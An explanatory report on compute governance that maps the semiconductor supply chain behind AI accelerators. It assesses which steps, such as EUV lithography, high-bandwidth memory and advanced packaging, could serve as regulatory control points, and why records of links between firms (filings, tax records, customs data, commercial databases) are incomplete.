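# Mapping supply and ownership links among chip firms for compute governance, and how far web-extracted maps can be trusted

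## What is a control point, and why would a regulator need a map of chip firms?

Compute governance steers the development of artificial intelligence (AI) through rules on who may make, buy, hold or use the hardware it runs on. That hardware, called "compute", consists mainly of specialised chips called AI accelerators, which developers install by the thousand in data centres. Several governments already do this. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The European Union's AI Act sets extra requirements for general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

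Rules of this kind work best at a control point, which is a step in chipmaking where few firms can do the job, buyers have no quick substitute, and some government can regulate the firms involved. To find one, a regulator has to know which companies supply, cooperate with and own one another, but most of these links are hidden in private contracts. Researchers have recently tried to use language models to extract some of them from company web pages. The fullest attempt, *Reconstructing temporal multi-relational firm networks at scale using large language models* (Köse, Diem and colleagues, 2026), produced a network of over 1,300 semiconductor firms. How far a government could trust such a network depends on whether its links are real, how many real links are missing, and whether a control point can be identified from the network's structure.

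### From design software to data centre

*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) follows an accelerator from Nvidia, the leading seller, through the firms that help make it. Nvidia's engineers first lay out and simulate a circuit of billions of transistors using electronic design automation software, whose main vendors are Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA. Chip designers also license ready-made blocks of circuitry to save time. The British firm Arm is the most important licensor of processor cores.

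Nvidia then hands the design to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists two, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and Samsung. The foundry builds the circuit in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer, and it depends on other companies for its machines and materials. Lithography machines project the circuit pattern onto the wafer. The most advanced patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines. Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA sell the equipment that deposits, etches, cleans and inspects the layers. Shin-Etsu and SUMCO supply much of the silicon.

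The processor also needs fast memory close by. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking memory chips. TSMC joins the stacks to the processor in a single package, using a process called CoWoS that sets them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between the memory and the processor, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains.

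The remaining steps resemble ordinary electronics manufacturing. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet assemble and test the product, and server makers combine it with networking gear. A cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google then installs the racks in a data centre, for its own use or to rent out.

The real process is much less linear than this. Marciniak cites OECD figures of more than a thousand process steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialised chemicals. Even a cheap chemical can hold up production as surely as a missing machine if it must be extremely pure and the factory would need months to test another brand.

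### Why compute is governable, and what could change that

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for governing AI through hardware. It finds that compute stands out from the other inputs to AI (data, algorithms and skilled people) in four ways.

Computing power is detectable. A large AI cluster holds tens of thousands of chips and draws as much power as tens of thousands of American homes, so most big data centres show up on satellite images, although the images don't reveal what the computers are doing. Computing power is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas nobody can recall a published algorithm. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. Computing power is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and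 look up their speed and memory. Finally, its supply chain is concentrated, which strengthens the other three properties because a regulator who wants to count or withhold new chips has only a few factories to deal with. A rule limited to data-centre AI chips can also leave most computing alone, since Sastry and colleagues estimate that these made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

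The first of two objections is that compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, and the compute needed to reach a given level of capability keeps falling. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) collects estimates that it falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At those rates, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years at the slow end, or about 5 × 10²⁰ at the fast end. Sastry and colleagues reply that better algorithms help everyone, so the most capable models should still come from the few developers with the most hardware, as long as adding hardware keeps improving models. That seems right for rules aimed at the frontier, but it does little to support a rule meant to keep one fixed, dangerous capability out of reach. Some specialised models also never needed much compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less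 than 10²³ operations to train.

The other objection is that cutting China off from AI chips would strengthen its incentive to build a supply chain free of American involvement. Sastry and colleagues warned of this, and said a separate chain would reduce everyone's ability to govern AI through compute. Nearly three years later, such a chain partly exists. Deng (2026) reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* that the two Chinese designers were set to dominate the country's AI server market, and Nvidia says it is "effectively foreclosed" from selling data-centre chips there.

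Further upstream, the Chinese chain is weaker. The foundry SMIC can make an advanced phone processor with deep ultraviolet lithography (DUV), the generation before EUV, but TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) judged that process unviable for data-centre AI chips because too few of them would work. Killian (2026) relayed a report of Chinese-made DUV machines in *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift*. China also has a prototype EUV machine, built with parts from older ASML systems. Beijing wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Builds EUV Prototype Using Older ASML Components, Eyes 2028 Chipmaking* (2025). No Chinese memory maker was producing HBM in volume as of late November 2026, Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record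 year as Huawei ships HBM*.

Huawei may yet find a way around the need for ASML's EUV machines. Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) covered its plan for a new chip architecture. Mass-producing 1.4-nanometre chips that way would contradict the industry's consensus that production at that level requires EUV. For now, chip design inside China no longer has the concentration that compute governance relies on, but EUV lithography and HBM still do.

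### Three tests

A step with very few suppliers and no quick substitute is a chokepoint. It becomes a control point when a government can also impose and enforce a rule there.

Roughly counting suppliers is the easy part of identifying a control point, and market shares give a first answer. Server assembly has too many suppliers to qualify, because a buyer unhappy with Hon Hai can go to Quanta, Wiwynn or Wistron. EUV lithography passes this test because it has only one maker.

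Substitution is harder to judge, because the question is how long it would take. According to Marciniak, that depends on the cost of switching, how long a customer needs to qualify a new supplier, the stocks on hand, and how long new capacity takes to build. Price is a poor guide. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, points out that an upstream input is often such a small share of the final cost that even a steep price rise barely matters, while losing the input stops production.

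Shortages can also be a misleading guide to control points. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers. AI firms short of wafers could therefore outbid phone makers for them, while those short of HBM had few other buyers to outbid. Yet TSMC was about as hard to replace in making wafers as in packaging. Packaging was the tightest constraint in late 2024 and early 2025, and although the shortage eased as TSMC expanded, TSMC still controlled the supply.

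Governments differ in which parts of the supply chain they can reach. Akimitsu draws on the political scientists Farrell and Newman, who argued that states with jurisdiction over the central firms of an economic network can deny their adversaries access to it. China produces almost all the world's gallium, a metal used in some semiconductors, so gallium is a control point for Beijing and a vulnerability for Washington. A government's reach can also extend past its borders. According to Epoch AI's components explorer, the South Korean company Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers in December 2024. New American export controls then effectively ended those sales.

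### Firms as points, relations as links

All three tests depend partly on relations between companies, and a network is the usual way to record these. Each firm is a point, and a link joins two points, in most cases with a direction. Köse and colleagues record three kinds of link. A supply link runs from seller to buyer, and an ownership link runs from the owner to the company whose shares it holds. A partnership, such as joint design work, has no seller or owner, so they treat it as running both ways. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) represents the whole AI industry in the same way, from hardware makers and the people who label training data to the users of finished products.

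Seven firms are enough to show how this works:

| From | To | Kind of link | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeiss SMT | ASML | Supply | Mirrors for EUV machines |
| ASML | TSMC | Supply | EUV machines |
| TSMC | Nvidia | Supply | Processor wafers |
| Nvidia | Amazon | Supply | Accelerators for data centres |
| Amazon | Annapurna Labs | Ownership | Amazon's own chip-design arm |
| Annapurna Labs | Marvell | Partnership (both ways) | Design work on Amazon's Trainium chip |

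Zeiss SMT, a German optics firm, is the only supplier of some of ASML's mirrors, as heise's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system* notes. It sits three links above Nvidia in the supply chain, so a regulator who asked Nvidia for a list of its direct suppliers would not learn of it. Asking Nvidia about suppliers further up the chain might not help much either. *Predicting the Financial Impact of Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a global survey in which most companies understood their supply-chain risks only as far as their immediate suppliers.

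The lower half of the table shows why a map needs more than one kind of link. Supply links alone show Amazon only as a customer of Nvidia, but the ownership link shows that it is also a competitor, because it owns a chip-design business. A single pair of firms can have several links at once. Köse and colleagues give the example of Nvidia's planned $100 billion investment in OpenAI, a major customer, which is meant to help OpenAI buy Nvidia's chips.

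A network of this sort can miss suppliers. The link from Zeiss to ASML would look the same if ASML had five other mirror suppliers that no map-maker had found. A link alone also doesn't show the quantity supplied, the price or the time needed to replace the supplier. The map therefore helps most with counting suppliers and tracing firms to the governments that can regulate them. A regulator still needs engineers to judge whether one supplier could be substituted for another.

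### What a regulator could do with the map

A government might use a map of chip firms to choose where to place a rule, decide which firms a rule covers, find diverted chips, or notice when a control point weakens. These uses require different information, and an error that is harmless for one can make the map useless for another.

A regulator choosing where to place a rule needs to know what alternatives are open to those the rule will restrict. Sastry and colleagues observe that restricting one part of the supply chain puts pressure on others; a buyer who cannot get the best chips may combine larger numbers of weaker ones or rent computing time abroad. Omitting a supplier from the map is a serious mistake here, because if the map shows one maker of a component when there are two, buyers can avoid a rule placed on the first by switching to the second.

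Whether export rules cover a company depends largely on who owns it. Nvidia's annual report describes American licence requirements that apply to any customer that has its headquarters in China or certain other countries, or whose ultimate parent (the company at the top of its chain of ownership) does. The United States also keeps an Entity List of foreign parties to which controlled exports need a licence. It added Huawei and its affiliates in 2019 (Lee, 2026, *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*). To apply either rule, an official has to know who owns whom. An official who relies on a false link could block a legitimate company's purchases, while a missing link could let a restricted group buy through a subsidiary.

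Chips are diverted when a lawful buyer, or someone posing as one, passes them on to a forbidden user. Ansari argues that export controls depend on detecting diversion through third countries but do not themselves provide a way to detect it. Barnett adds that tracking new chips as they leave a handful of factories is much easier than tracking chips already sold, and that smuggled chips may have no formal records at all. An international registry of AI chips, one of the proposals Sastry and colleagues discuss, would address this problem directly. A map of firms cannot be used to track individual chips. At best, it could help an investigator find a reseller with unusual connections, but smugglers have no reason to disclose theirs.

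Regulators need a frequently updated map to notice a control point weakening, because the evidence is in changes such as a Chinese foundry's first order for a Chinese lithography machine or a new supplier of HBM. These may also be the links that firms have most reason to keep secret. Downing reports, without naming a source, that Huawei already ships its own HBM.

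## Where are the control points, judging by market shares and expert mapping?

Analysts usually look for chokepoints by hand. They list what goes into a chip, find the firms that sell each item, and record each firm's and country's market share. They treat an item with one dominant seller as a possible chokepoint.

### Mapping the chain by hand

Even the simplified list of chipmaking inputs in an annex to the OECD's *Promoting the Growth of the Semiconductor Ecosystem in the Philippines* is long. Design requires software and licensed blocks of circuitry. Making blank wafers requires silicon, crystal-growing furnaces and cutting machines. Fabrication uses hundreds of inputs, including photomasks (the stencils that carry the circuit pattern), photoresist (a light-sensitive coating), special gases, and separate tools for lithography, etching, deposition, polishing and inspection. Packaging requires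 metal frames, bonding wire, resins and more machines.

The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Supply Chain Explorer* is a free online tool that maps the supply chain for advanced processors, using data from researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They divide production into stages and processes, attach tools and materials to each process, and list each input's suppliers. In July 2025 they added market shares by company and replaced most of the 2019 figures with 2024 ones, largely from a TechInsights database of equipment sales. A filter highlights concentrated inputs, shading an input darkest if suppliers from a single country hold more than 75% of the market, and more lightly if suppliers from two or three countries together hold that much.

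The filter is good at finding machines that rarely make the news. In *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, Lin applied it to data from around 2021 and found that one Austrian company, EV Group, made 83% of the tools that align and bond wafers. Two Japanese companies, Screen and Tokyo Electron, made 96% of the machines for advanced lithography that coat wafers with photoresist, which ASML's scanners need to print patterns.

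The OECD's *Mapping the semiconductor value chain* (June 2025) examined the industry by segment and found critical inputs concentrated in a few regions. According to the OECD's later *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), ASML had over 80% of the market in advanced lithography, as did TSMC in advanced AI chip fabrication and Nvidia in graphics processors for AI. The top three companies together had over 60% of the market in each of high-bandwidth memory, design software and cloud computing.

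Maps like these depend on easily overlooked judgement calls, such as which country a company belongs to. The Explorer uses the country where the company's ultimate parent has its headquarters. Mattson Technology, the leading seller of a tool that strips leftover photoresist, is based in the United States, but Beijing E-Town bought it in 2016. Its sales therefore count as Chinese, and they are the main reason China ties with Japan at 35% of that small market. The national share would mislead an official who wants to know whether Washington has any power over Mattson.

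### Putting a number on concentration

Competition authorities compare markets using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). They square each seller's percentage share and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and ten equal firms score 10 × 10² = 1,000. Squaring the shares gives the largest seller the most weight. A supplier with 90% of the market contributes 8,100, and the total is 8,200 if one rival has the other 10%, or 8,110 if ten rivals have 1% each. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms with the same score.

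Akimitsu compiled the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration for the layers of the AI supply chain, with figures as of July 2026. American merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Design software scores 2,030, equivalent to about five firms of equal size. High-bandwidth memory scores 4,174 (2.4 firms), advanced packaging 8,100 (1.2 firms), and EUV lithography the maximum of 10,000 (one firm).

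Some of these scores carry less information than they seem to. The packaging score of 8,100 is just TSMC's 90% market share squared, so it adds nothing to that figure. This is because Akimitsu leaves out small suppliers when a source reports only their combined share, a sensible choice that makes each index a lower bound.

Whether a market counts as concentrated also depends on the cut-off. The three largest cloud companies hold 63% of their market, enough for the OECD's list of concentrated segments, but the cloud market's concentration index is 1,410, well below the American threshold of 1,800. That threshold helps officials decide whether a merger deserves scrutiny, and neither cut-off was designed to find control points. A government planning an export rule wants to know whether every adequate supplier falls under its own law or that of a cooperative ally.

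For that purpose, it can make more sense to calculate the index by country. Akimitsu's score of 4,174 for high-bandwidth memory fits shares of about 57%, 22% and 21% for the three makers. Two of them, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean, so South Korea has nearly 80% of the market and the index by country is about 6,600. The score by company therefore greatly understates Seoul's position. Akimitsu found an even larger gap among developers of frontier AI models, who score around 500 by organisation and over 5,000 by country.

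All of this assumes the analyst has defined the market correctly. The OECD says it did not formally define markets for its list. Akimitsu is too confident in arguing that the problem is already settled for steps such as EUV lithography and advanced packaging because chipmakers have no substitute for them. In lithography, the concentration score changes with the tools counted. EUV machines alone score 10,000. Immersion DUV, the best of the previous generation, scores about 8,360 on Lin's figures, which give ASML 91% and Nikon 9%. If all lithography tools count as one market, the 2024 shares by country (79% Dutch and 17% Japanese) give about 6,530. The right score to use depends on which chips the rule is meant to stop, and SMIC already makes advanced phone processors without EUV.

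Packaging raises a similar problem. TSMC does 90% of CoWoS packaging, which is unsurprising because CoWoS is its own process. We need to know whether Samsung or Intel could package an AI accelerator by another method, and TSMC's share of CoWoS doesn't show that. The OECD reports that both companies have been expanding their in-house packaging, but that there is less public information on market shares at this step.

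### The main candidates

The table gives recent shares for the main steps. It lists the governments of the places where the leading firms are headquartered or, for gallium, where production takes place.

| Step | Leading firms | Market share | Date of figure | Governments with reach | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | 74% together | 2025 | United States, Germany | Akimitsu |
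| AI accelerators | Nvidia | 86% | 2025 | United States | Akimitsu |
| Fabrication of the most advanced chips | TSMC | 90% | 2024 | Taiwan | OECD |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | About 57% for SK Hynix, 100% together | 2025 | South Korea, United States | Akimitsu |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | TSMC | 90% | 2025 | Taiwan | Akimitsu |
| EUV lithography | ASML | 100% | 2026 | Netherlands | Akimitsu |
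| Photoresist-coating machines for EUV and DUV | Screen, Tokyo Electron | 96% together | About 2021 | Japan | Lin |
| Deposition tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research | 61% for US firms | 2024 | United States, Japan | CSET |
| Dry etching tools | Lam Research, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron | 59% for US firms, 29% for Japanese | 2024 | United States, Japan | CSET |
| Polishing tools | Applied Materials | 60% for US firms | 2024 | United States | CSET |
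| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO and three others | 90% together | 2025 | Japan and others | Akimitsu |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 63% together | 2025 | United States | Akimitsu |
| Raw gallium | Chinese producers | 99% | 2025 | China | Akimitsu |

Old market shares circulate for years, so their dates matter. Akimitsu's paper puts 92% of leading-edge fabrication in Taiwan and labels this a 2025 market figure, but credits it to a 2021 report. The OECD's 90% figure for TSMC is newer. Concentration is even higher for AI accelerators, as TSMC's leadership said in 2024 that 99% of them worldwide used its technology. A share can also go out of date within a year. In 2025 the OECD cited an estimate that Nvidia had 54% of China's accelerator market and Huawei 28%, but Nvidia now says it is effectively shut out of that market.

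EUV lithography is the clearest control point in the table, because the Dutch government already restricts exports of ASML's machines. High-bandwidth memory comes close, with three makers in two allied countries. Fabrication and packaging are about as concentrated, but TSMC dominates both, so a regulator who counts them as separate control points is relying on the same company and the same government for each.

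Design software is a weaker candidate for a control point than its American ownership suggests. Lin points out that software and licensed designs are easier to transfer and use than physical equipment, which could make chip design hard to control over the long term.

No government can control all of these steps alone. Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated, exposing bottlenecks* (2025) puts the US share at 68% of design software and licensed circuitry and 47% of manufacturing equipment, but only 10% of wafer fabrication and 3% of assembly, testing and packaging. Washington can partly make up for this by restricting foreign products, as it did with Samsung's memory sales to China. Still, few governments are involved. EconPol's *Complexities and Dependencies in the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* used trade data and found only nine countries that are consistently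 among the top three suppliers of chips, materials or equipment.

### How long they might last

Chinese toolmakers are gaining market share, at very different speeds for different tools. Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen analysed the Explorer's updated data for CSET in *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive* (2025). Between 2019 and 2024, Chinese firms' share of world sales rose from about 2% to 11% for dry etching tools, and from 2% to 7% for deposition tools. Their share for polishing tools rose from 1.5% in 2022 to almost 11% in 2023, nearly all of it due to one company, Hwatsing.

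Chinese firms gained little in the harder technologies. They had less than 1% of the market for atomic layer deposition, which builds up films one layer of atoms at a time and is critical for the most advanced chips, and their gain in lithography was negligible. The Dutch share of lithography rose by 11 percentage points over the same five years, at Japan's expense, which made that step more concentrated. American firms also gained 28 points in tools for advanced packaging and now hold 65% of that market. This gives the US government some influence over advanced packaging, a step that Taiwan dominates.

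More recent evidence is consistent with this. 24/7 Wall St.'s *China’s Semiconductor Equipment Companies Gain Share Despite U.S. Sanctions* (2026) reports average revenue growth of 30.5% in 2025 for Chinese toolmakers, against 9.3% for the leading foreign ones. But the Chinese firms start from a small base. If those rates applied to deposition tools, American firms with 61% of the market would still add well over twice as much in sales as Chinese firms with 7%. Results also varied widely among the foreign firms, from a 1.6% fall in revenue at Applied Materials to 28.4% growth at Lam Research.

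Market shares inside China are probably a better guide than world shares to how long a control on China will work. An embargo on a tool stops working once Chinese factories can buy a good enough substitute at home, which could happen while American firms still hold most of the world market. Domestic equipment had reached 21% of the Chinese market by the second quarter of 2025, according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025), but that figure doesn't separate simple tools from difficult ones.

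The quality of tools for making advanced chips matters most. TrendForce's *China Semicon Equipment* describes early Chinese tools capable of making 7-nanometre chips, roughly the generation SMIC reached with DUV. TrendForce thinks the main obstacle is that Chinese toolmakers don't work closely with factories running advanced processes, where they could learn why chips fail and fix their machines. According to Yole Group, China still depends on foreign vendors for high-end inspection as well as lithography.

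On this evidence, polishing, etching and ordinary deposition tools are already poor control points for stopping China from making older chips, and they may not work for advanced chips much longer. Atomic layer deposition and high-end inspection tools look more durable. EUV should last longest, at least until 2028 to 2030, when people have predicted that China's prototype will produce working chips. Fabrication and high-bandwidth memory depend partly on these tools, so how long they remain control points depends on how well the equipment controls hold.

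The controls themselves shorten that life. Feldgoise and Dohmen think the controls have almost certainly increased demand for Chinese tools. Enforcing them is also expensive for the countries involved. Caixin Global reports that China bought $38 billion of equipment from five leading foreign toolmakers in 2024. China accounted for 44% of Tokyo Electron's revenue and 36% of both ASML's and Applied Materials'. That expense can make a government hesitate to use a chokepoint even when it has full legal authority over it.

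### What market shares leave out

Market shares show who sells today but not how long a buyer would need to replace that seller, which can differ greatly between two steps with nearly identical scores. ASML's EUV monopoly scores 10,000 because nobody else has brought such a machine to market. China's gallium production scores 9,804, up from 9,401 in 2020, because the last producers elsewhere stopped. Gallium is a by-product that refiners recover in traces while processing aluminium ore, and Akimitsu concludes that China's dominance comes from its investment in processing capacity rather than its geology. Other countries could presumably rebuild that capacity long before anyone matched ASML.

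Technical complexity is a rough guide to how long equipment would take to replace. The Explorer describes crystal-growing furnaces and crystal-cutting machines as relatively low in value and complexity, and Lin infers that countries could replace them fairly easily even though the market is highly concentrated. Chinese firms gained more in polishing tools in one year than in lithography tools in five, which fits this idea, since CSET considers polishing tools less complex than other fabrication equipment and lithography tools the most complex.

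Production capacity is also a poor guide to control points, because a factory optimised for power or analog chips cannot make advanced logic or memory. A later OECD study of wafer factories found that the ten largest manufacturers have only about half of world capacity, but most of that capacity is useless to a company that has lost its supply of AI chips.

Sales figures also lag behind technology. A prototype has no market share. The CSET data exclude tools that a conglomerate makes only for its own use, so these shares would not change if Huawei equipped a factory with machines it had built itself.

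The other blind spot is obscure suppliers several steps up the chain. Analysts tend to start with the expensive parts, and the OECD says its list of firms focuses on some of the highest-value areas. Gallium would not make such a list. Price is not a useful warning either, because, as Akimitsu notes, gallium is a negligible part of a chip's cost. If gallium made up 0.1% of that cost and its price tripled, a chip using the same amount would cost only 0.2% more, but without gallium the chip could not be made at all.

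China has already used this control point. It required licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024, after which the price outside China rose sharply. But Akimitsu's figure is for China as a whole, so it cannot be used to identify the refineries or their customers.

The market shares in the table also don't show which suppliers a product depends on. ASML has a 100% share of EUV machines, but it depends on Zeiss for their mirrors. ASML considered the relationship important enough to buy 24.9% of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes its optics, and it bought the supplier of its light sources outright. Both purchases appear in ownership records.

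## What records of links between chip firms exist, and why is there no ground truth?

Many governments keep registers of who owns companies, but nobody keeps a register of who sells to whom. When Zeiss sells mirrors to ASML, the sale may leave traces in several kinds of record, each kept for another purpose, such as collecting tax or informing shareholders.

| Record | Who compiles it | What puts a link on record | Who can see it |
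|---|---|---|---|
| Company filings | Listed companies | A customer or supplier big enough to report | Anyone |
| Value-added tax records | National tax offices | A taxable sale between two domestic firms | The tax office, sometimes researchers |
| Customs declarations | Customs authorities | Goods crossing a border | Mainly the authorities |
| Bank payments | Banks | A payment between two clients | The bank, sometimes researchers |
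| Commercial databases | Firms such as Bloomberg and FactSet | A public disclosure that an analyst finds | Subscribers |

None of these is a ground truth for the chip industry, meaning a trusted record of the real links that a researcher could check a map against.

### Company filings

Shareholders want to know if a company depends on one big customer, so American rules require listed companies to disclose any customer that brings in more than 10% of annual revenue. Culot, Podrecca and colleagues estimate in *Using supply chain databases in academic research* that this rule yields about 2,000 links a year across all industries.

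Many of these disclosures don't name the customer. Nvidia reported that two unnamed direct customers accounted for 22% (about $47.5 billion) and 14% (about $30 billion) of its revenue in the year to January 2026. Comparing filings over time doesn't help much. Fortune (2025) reported that "Customer A" and "Customer B" made up 23% and 16% of quarterly revenue in mid-2025. The buyers with those labels a year earlier had made up 14% and 11%, and an outsider can't tell whether they were the same companies. Nvidia reported one customer at 16% for the quarter to July 2026, and three customers at 16%, 15% and 13% for the half-year. EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* points out that these figures don't establish which of the three, if any, was the 16% customer in the quarter.

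Even a name might not identify the company that ends up using the chips. Nvidia's direct customers include distributors and server makers as well as cloud companies. Some indirect customers who buy through them each account for 10% or more of Nvidia's revenue, but Nvidia can only estimate these amounts from purchase orders, product specifications and its own sales data. Customers with headquarters in Taiwan paid Nvidia $42.3 billion that year. Nvidia estimates in its *Segment Information* that 76% of its data-centre revenue from them came from end customers in the United States and Europe. That leaves up to $10 billion of data-centre products for end customers elsewhere, including Taiwan. An investigator looking for diverted chips would want a breakdown of that remainder.

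A percentage threshold also reveals much more about small sellers than large ones. Ten percent of Nvidia's revenue is $21.6 billion, so a buyer could spend $21 billion in a year without Nvidia having to report it. A parts maker with sales of $50 million has to report any customer that spends more than $5 million. This may be one reason why, as Culot and colleagues found, suppliers disclose most of the known links, even for large American buyers.

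Chinese listed companies typically report only their five largest suppliers and customers. A chip factory buys hundreds of inputs, so most of its suppliers are left out. These tend to include the makers of cheap but essential inputs, such as very pure chemicals, because suppliers are ranked by how much the company spends with them. Huawei isn't listed on a stock exchange, so the rules for listed companies don't apply to it.

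### Tax records

Value-added tax (VAT) produces much better data. A firm charges the tax on its sales and reclaims what it paid on its purchases, which gives the tax office a reason to record both the seller and the buyer. Countries that collect this information for each sale have a nearly complete record of domestic trade. Pichler, Diem and colleagues (2023), in *Building an alliance to map global supply networks*, judged VAT records to be the most complete information available on supply links. About 170 countries collect the tax. By 2023 researchers had mapped nearly all domestic trade between firms in Belgium, Chile, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, Hungary, Kenya, Rwanda, Spain, Turkey, Uganda and several Indian states.

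A rough comparison suggests that other sources leave out many links. Pichler and colleagues estimate that there are 300 million firms and 13 billion supply links worldwide, or about 43 links per firm. Mungo and Moran (2023), in *Revealing production networks from firm growth dynamics*, used FactSet's commercial data and had 178,911 links among 16,401 companies, or about 11 each. Their sample excludes links to companies outside it, which explains part of the gap. But the companies in it have years of published accounts and are mostly far larger than the average business, so they should have many more links than average. Some firms in the tax data have tens of thousands of suppliers.

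None of the countries on that list has a leading firm at the main control points. The United States has no VAT. China already has suitable procedures for collecting the data, but Pichler and colleagues expect that governments on bad terms will not share such detailed records in the foreseeable future.

The bigger problem is that these records cover only sales within a country. Of the four supply links in the first section's seven-firm network, three cross a border (Zeiss to ASML, ASML to TSMC, and TSMC to Nvidia). The fourth, from Nvidia to Amazon, is inside the United States, which has no VAT. Even if every tax office in the world published its VAT records, all four links could still be missing, unless the seller bills through a subsidiary in the buyer's country.

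Reporting thresholds can also leave links out of the data. *Reconstructing supply networks* (Mungo, Brintrup and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding that VAT datasets without a threshold are very similar across countries, whereas incomplete datasets usually have fewer links, which probably biases many of the statistics computed from them. If a record gives only an amount and a date, an official can't tell whether the buyer was paying for photoresist or office cleaning.

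Bank payment records have similar strengths and weaknesses. Mungo and colleagues describe them as extremely detailed for firms that use the same bank. But one bank's data omit other banks' clients, and not every payment reflects a supply relationship.

### Customs and shipping records

Customs authorities record trade that the tax office misses, because importers and exporters have to declare goods that cross a border. According to Pichler and colleagues, these data have excellent coverage and detail, and researchers have already joined them to VAT records. The European Union could go furthest in combining the two. Its members already collect data on each firm's trade in goods with other member states, and joining these to VAT records would map economies that make up nearly 20% of world output. Adding customs data on trade with the rest of the world would extend the map to almost 40% of global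 trade.

Such a map should include Zeiss's sales to ASML and ASML's sales to TSMC, the links on either side of the EUV chokepoint. It doesn't exist yet, and outsiders might never see it if it were built, since even the national maps are typically closed to researchers and policymakers.

Private companies can get some shipping documents. Mungo and Moran note that FactSet uses bills of lading, the papers that a carrier issues for a cargo. But these record the movement of goods, which can take a different route from the sale. Nvidia warns that the place it ships to may differ from the customer's headquarters, and that the end customer may be in yet another place. A chip that TSMC makes for Nvidia can go straight to a server factory in Asia without passing through Nvidia's premises in California. Design software and licences for processor cores can cross borders as downloads, with no cargo to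 declare.

### Commercial databases

Investors pay for databases that gather scattered disclosures. Culot and colleagues examined Bloomberg SPLC, FactSet Supply Chain Relationships and Mergent Supply Chain. The providers' analysts read annual reports, other filings, investor call transcripts, press releases and company websites, and turn each disclosure into a standard record. In September 2022, Bloomberg had 490,000 active links among about 28,000 listed companies, and FactSet had 270,000 among 25,000.

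The databases focus on listed companies, and include a private company only if it has a disclosed link with a listed one. Their analysts usually process the annual reports of companies traded in the United States within two months, but may take up to a year to process others, which come in many formats and languages. A link's recorded start date is the day someone processed the information. Bloomberg then keeps the link for four years, which it assumes is the average length of a contract. A sale by an American toolmaker to a Chinese factory, disclosed just before the United States tightened its export rules in 2022, could therefore have remained in Bloomberg's data as an active link until 2026.

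Culot and colleagues compared the suppliers that Bloomberg, FactSet and Mergent record for the largest listed firms in three industries: oil and coal products, transport equipment, and computers and electronics. On average, the databases shared 43% of suppliers, while 40% appeared only in Bloomberg and 17% only in FactSet and Mergent. Mergent resells FactSet's data, so the comparison is effectively between two sources. Some of the disagreement arises because the databases make different assumptions about how long a link lasts and whether it belongs to a subsidiary or its parent.

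The figures were even lower in a wider sample of 105 large firms in 20 countries. In 2020, customers with a known sales value accounted for about 15% of the average firm's revenue in Bloomberg and 2.4% in FactSet. FactSet listed 46 customers per firm on average but had a sales value for fewer than one of them. Customers without a value add nothing to the percentage, so the low figure doesn't mean that FactSet missed nearly all the customers. Bloomberg's lead comes largely from estimates, which make up 62% of its sales values. Without them, both databases have a value for about 28,000 links, as one would expect if their analysts read the same filings.

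Coverage is probably worst in Asia, where most chips are made. Staff at Bloomberg and FactSet told Culot and colleagues that Asian firms were more reluctant to reveal their customers than firms in large Western countries. Only a few people were interviewed and they gave no figures, but their impression fits Mungo and Moran's warning that FactSet's data lean strongly towards American firms. Earlier studies also found that the databases list more suppliers for companies that get more media attention, so an obscure toolmaker's suppliers are probably harder to trace.

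Some recorded links are wrong. One database confused the carmaker Mitsubishi with Mitsubishi Pencil, an unrelated stationery company, and so listed the carmaker as a supplier to supermarkets. Contract manufacturing causes a more systematic error. A component maker may report Apple as its customer when it really sells to Foxconn, which assembles Apple's products. The component's cost then counts twice, once by itself and once as part of Foxconn's bill. For 2021, Bloomberg's links implied that Apple's suppliers had charged it 167% of what its products cost to make. Nvidia also relies on contract manufacturers, so its links could contain the same error.

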